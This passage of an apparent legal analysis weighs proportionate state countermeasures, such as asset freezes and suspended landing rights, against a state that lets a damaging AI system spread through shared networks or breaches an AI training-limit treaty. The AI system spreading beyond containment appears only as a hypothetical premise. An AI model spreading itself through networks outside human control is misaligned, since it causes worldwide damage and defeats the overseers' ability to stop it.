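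The joint freeze would also be far too large for a countermeasure, at 240 times V's loss. That comparison somewhat overstates the harm to H, because H would still own the money. But if H could have earned 4 per cent a year on its reserves and now earned nothing, T's freeze would cost it $1.6 billion a year, and all twelve freezes together would cost it $19.2 billion. H's lost income would then exceed V's entire loss after about 38 days. A joint freeze of $2 billion, as security for V's claim, would be much easier to defend as proportionate. T's best course is to help V and to limit its own measures to clear cases of retorsion.

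**Case B.** T should first find out what the system has done to T's own networks. Suppose the system has cost T $1 billion. H knows about the system and refuses to stop it, so T can argue that H has broken the *Corfu Channel* duty towards T individually, although some governments doubt that this duty binds states in cyberspace. If the argument succeeds, T can suspend the air services treaty as an injured state. H's airlines may never recover their lost ticket sales, but countermeasures only have to be reversible as far as possible, and T can restore the landing rights in a day.

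The freeze is harder to justify in this way, because $40 billion is 40 times T's own loss. T could instead point to the $200 billion of damage worldwide, but it would then be enforcing a duty owed to all states and would need the disputed right. T could rely on its own injury for the more modest flight ban, where its right is fairly secure, and join the freeze only if it is willing to defend the disputed right.

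The jointly frozen assets are worth 2.4 times the worldwide loss, but on the same assumption about interest, freezing them for a year would cost H less than a tenth of that loss. Because the system is still spreading, the joint freeze might be proportionate. The twelve states would have a better case if four of them froze $160 billion first and the others joined only if H still refused to act. All twelve should let H use the frozen money to contain the system and to buy food and medicine.

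**Case C.** The outcome depends on which provision of the treaty H broke. If H let the laboratory train a system above the agreed limit, T lost what it had received in return for its own restraint. T is then injured and can take either measure without relying on the disputed right, though immunity may still protect the reserves. T also lost the security that the treaty was meant to provide, which is hard to price but supports a stronger response than T's $1 billion loss alone.

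If the system was within the limit and H only failed to contain it, T may have only the common interest that all parties share. T would then still need the disputed right of non-injured states to take countermeasures, unless the system had injured it in some other way. The treaty may also require T to go to an inspectorate or tribunal before it takes countermeasures. Those of the other eleven states that have not joined the treaty cannot rely on it, so they would have to justify their freezes as in case B.

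### What T should say in public

T should publish its legal reasons on the day it acts. If it wants the disputed right to become established, its statement will also serve as evidence of *opinio juris*. The statement should cover these points:

1. **The breach:** what H failed to do, when T warned it, and which duty it broke.
2. **T's standing:** why T is injured, if it is, and otherwise why H owed the duty to all states or to all parties to a treaty.
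3. **Each measure:** whether it is retorsion or a countermeasure and, if it is a countermeasure, which obligation T is suspending.
4. **The legal basis:** customary international law, not Article 54.
5. **The procedure:** the dates of T's demand and notice, its offer to negotiate, and the reason for any urgency.
6. **V's position:** its request, or the reason why T is acting without one.
7. **Proportionality:** the harm on which T relies, and the combined effect of all the states' measures.
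8. **The end point:** what H must do for T to lift the measures, and when T will review them.

T may want to call the freeze retorsion and add that, if immunity applies, the freeze is a lawful countermeasure. This would protect T if H sued, but it would make the statement weaker evidence of custom, because T would not be clearly claiming the disputed right.

In case B, if the system has not harmed T itself, the main passage on the flight ban could read:

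> H has allowed an AI system to spread through networks that all states depend on, and has rejected our demands to stop it. H owes every state a duty to take reasonable steps against this danger. Customary international law permits us to respond to H's breach of that duty. We are therefore suspending H's landing rights under our air services treaty as a countermeasure. We will restore them as soon as H has shut the system down and made reparation to the states it has harmed. We remain ready to negotiate.

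T's ministers should keep to this explanation in interviews. If one of them says that H must "pay a price", H will quote it as evidence that T aimed to punish.
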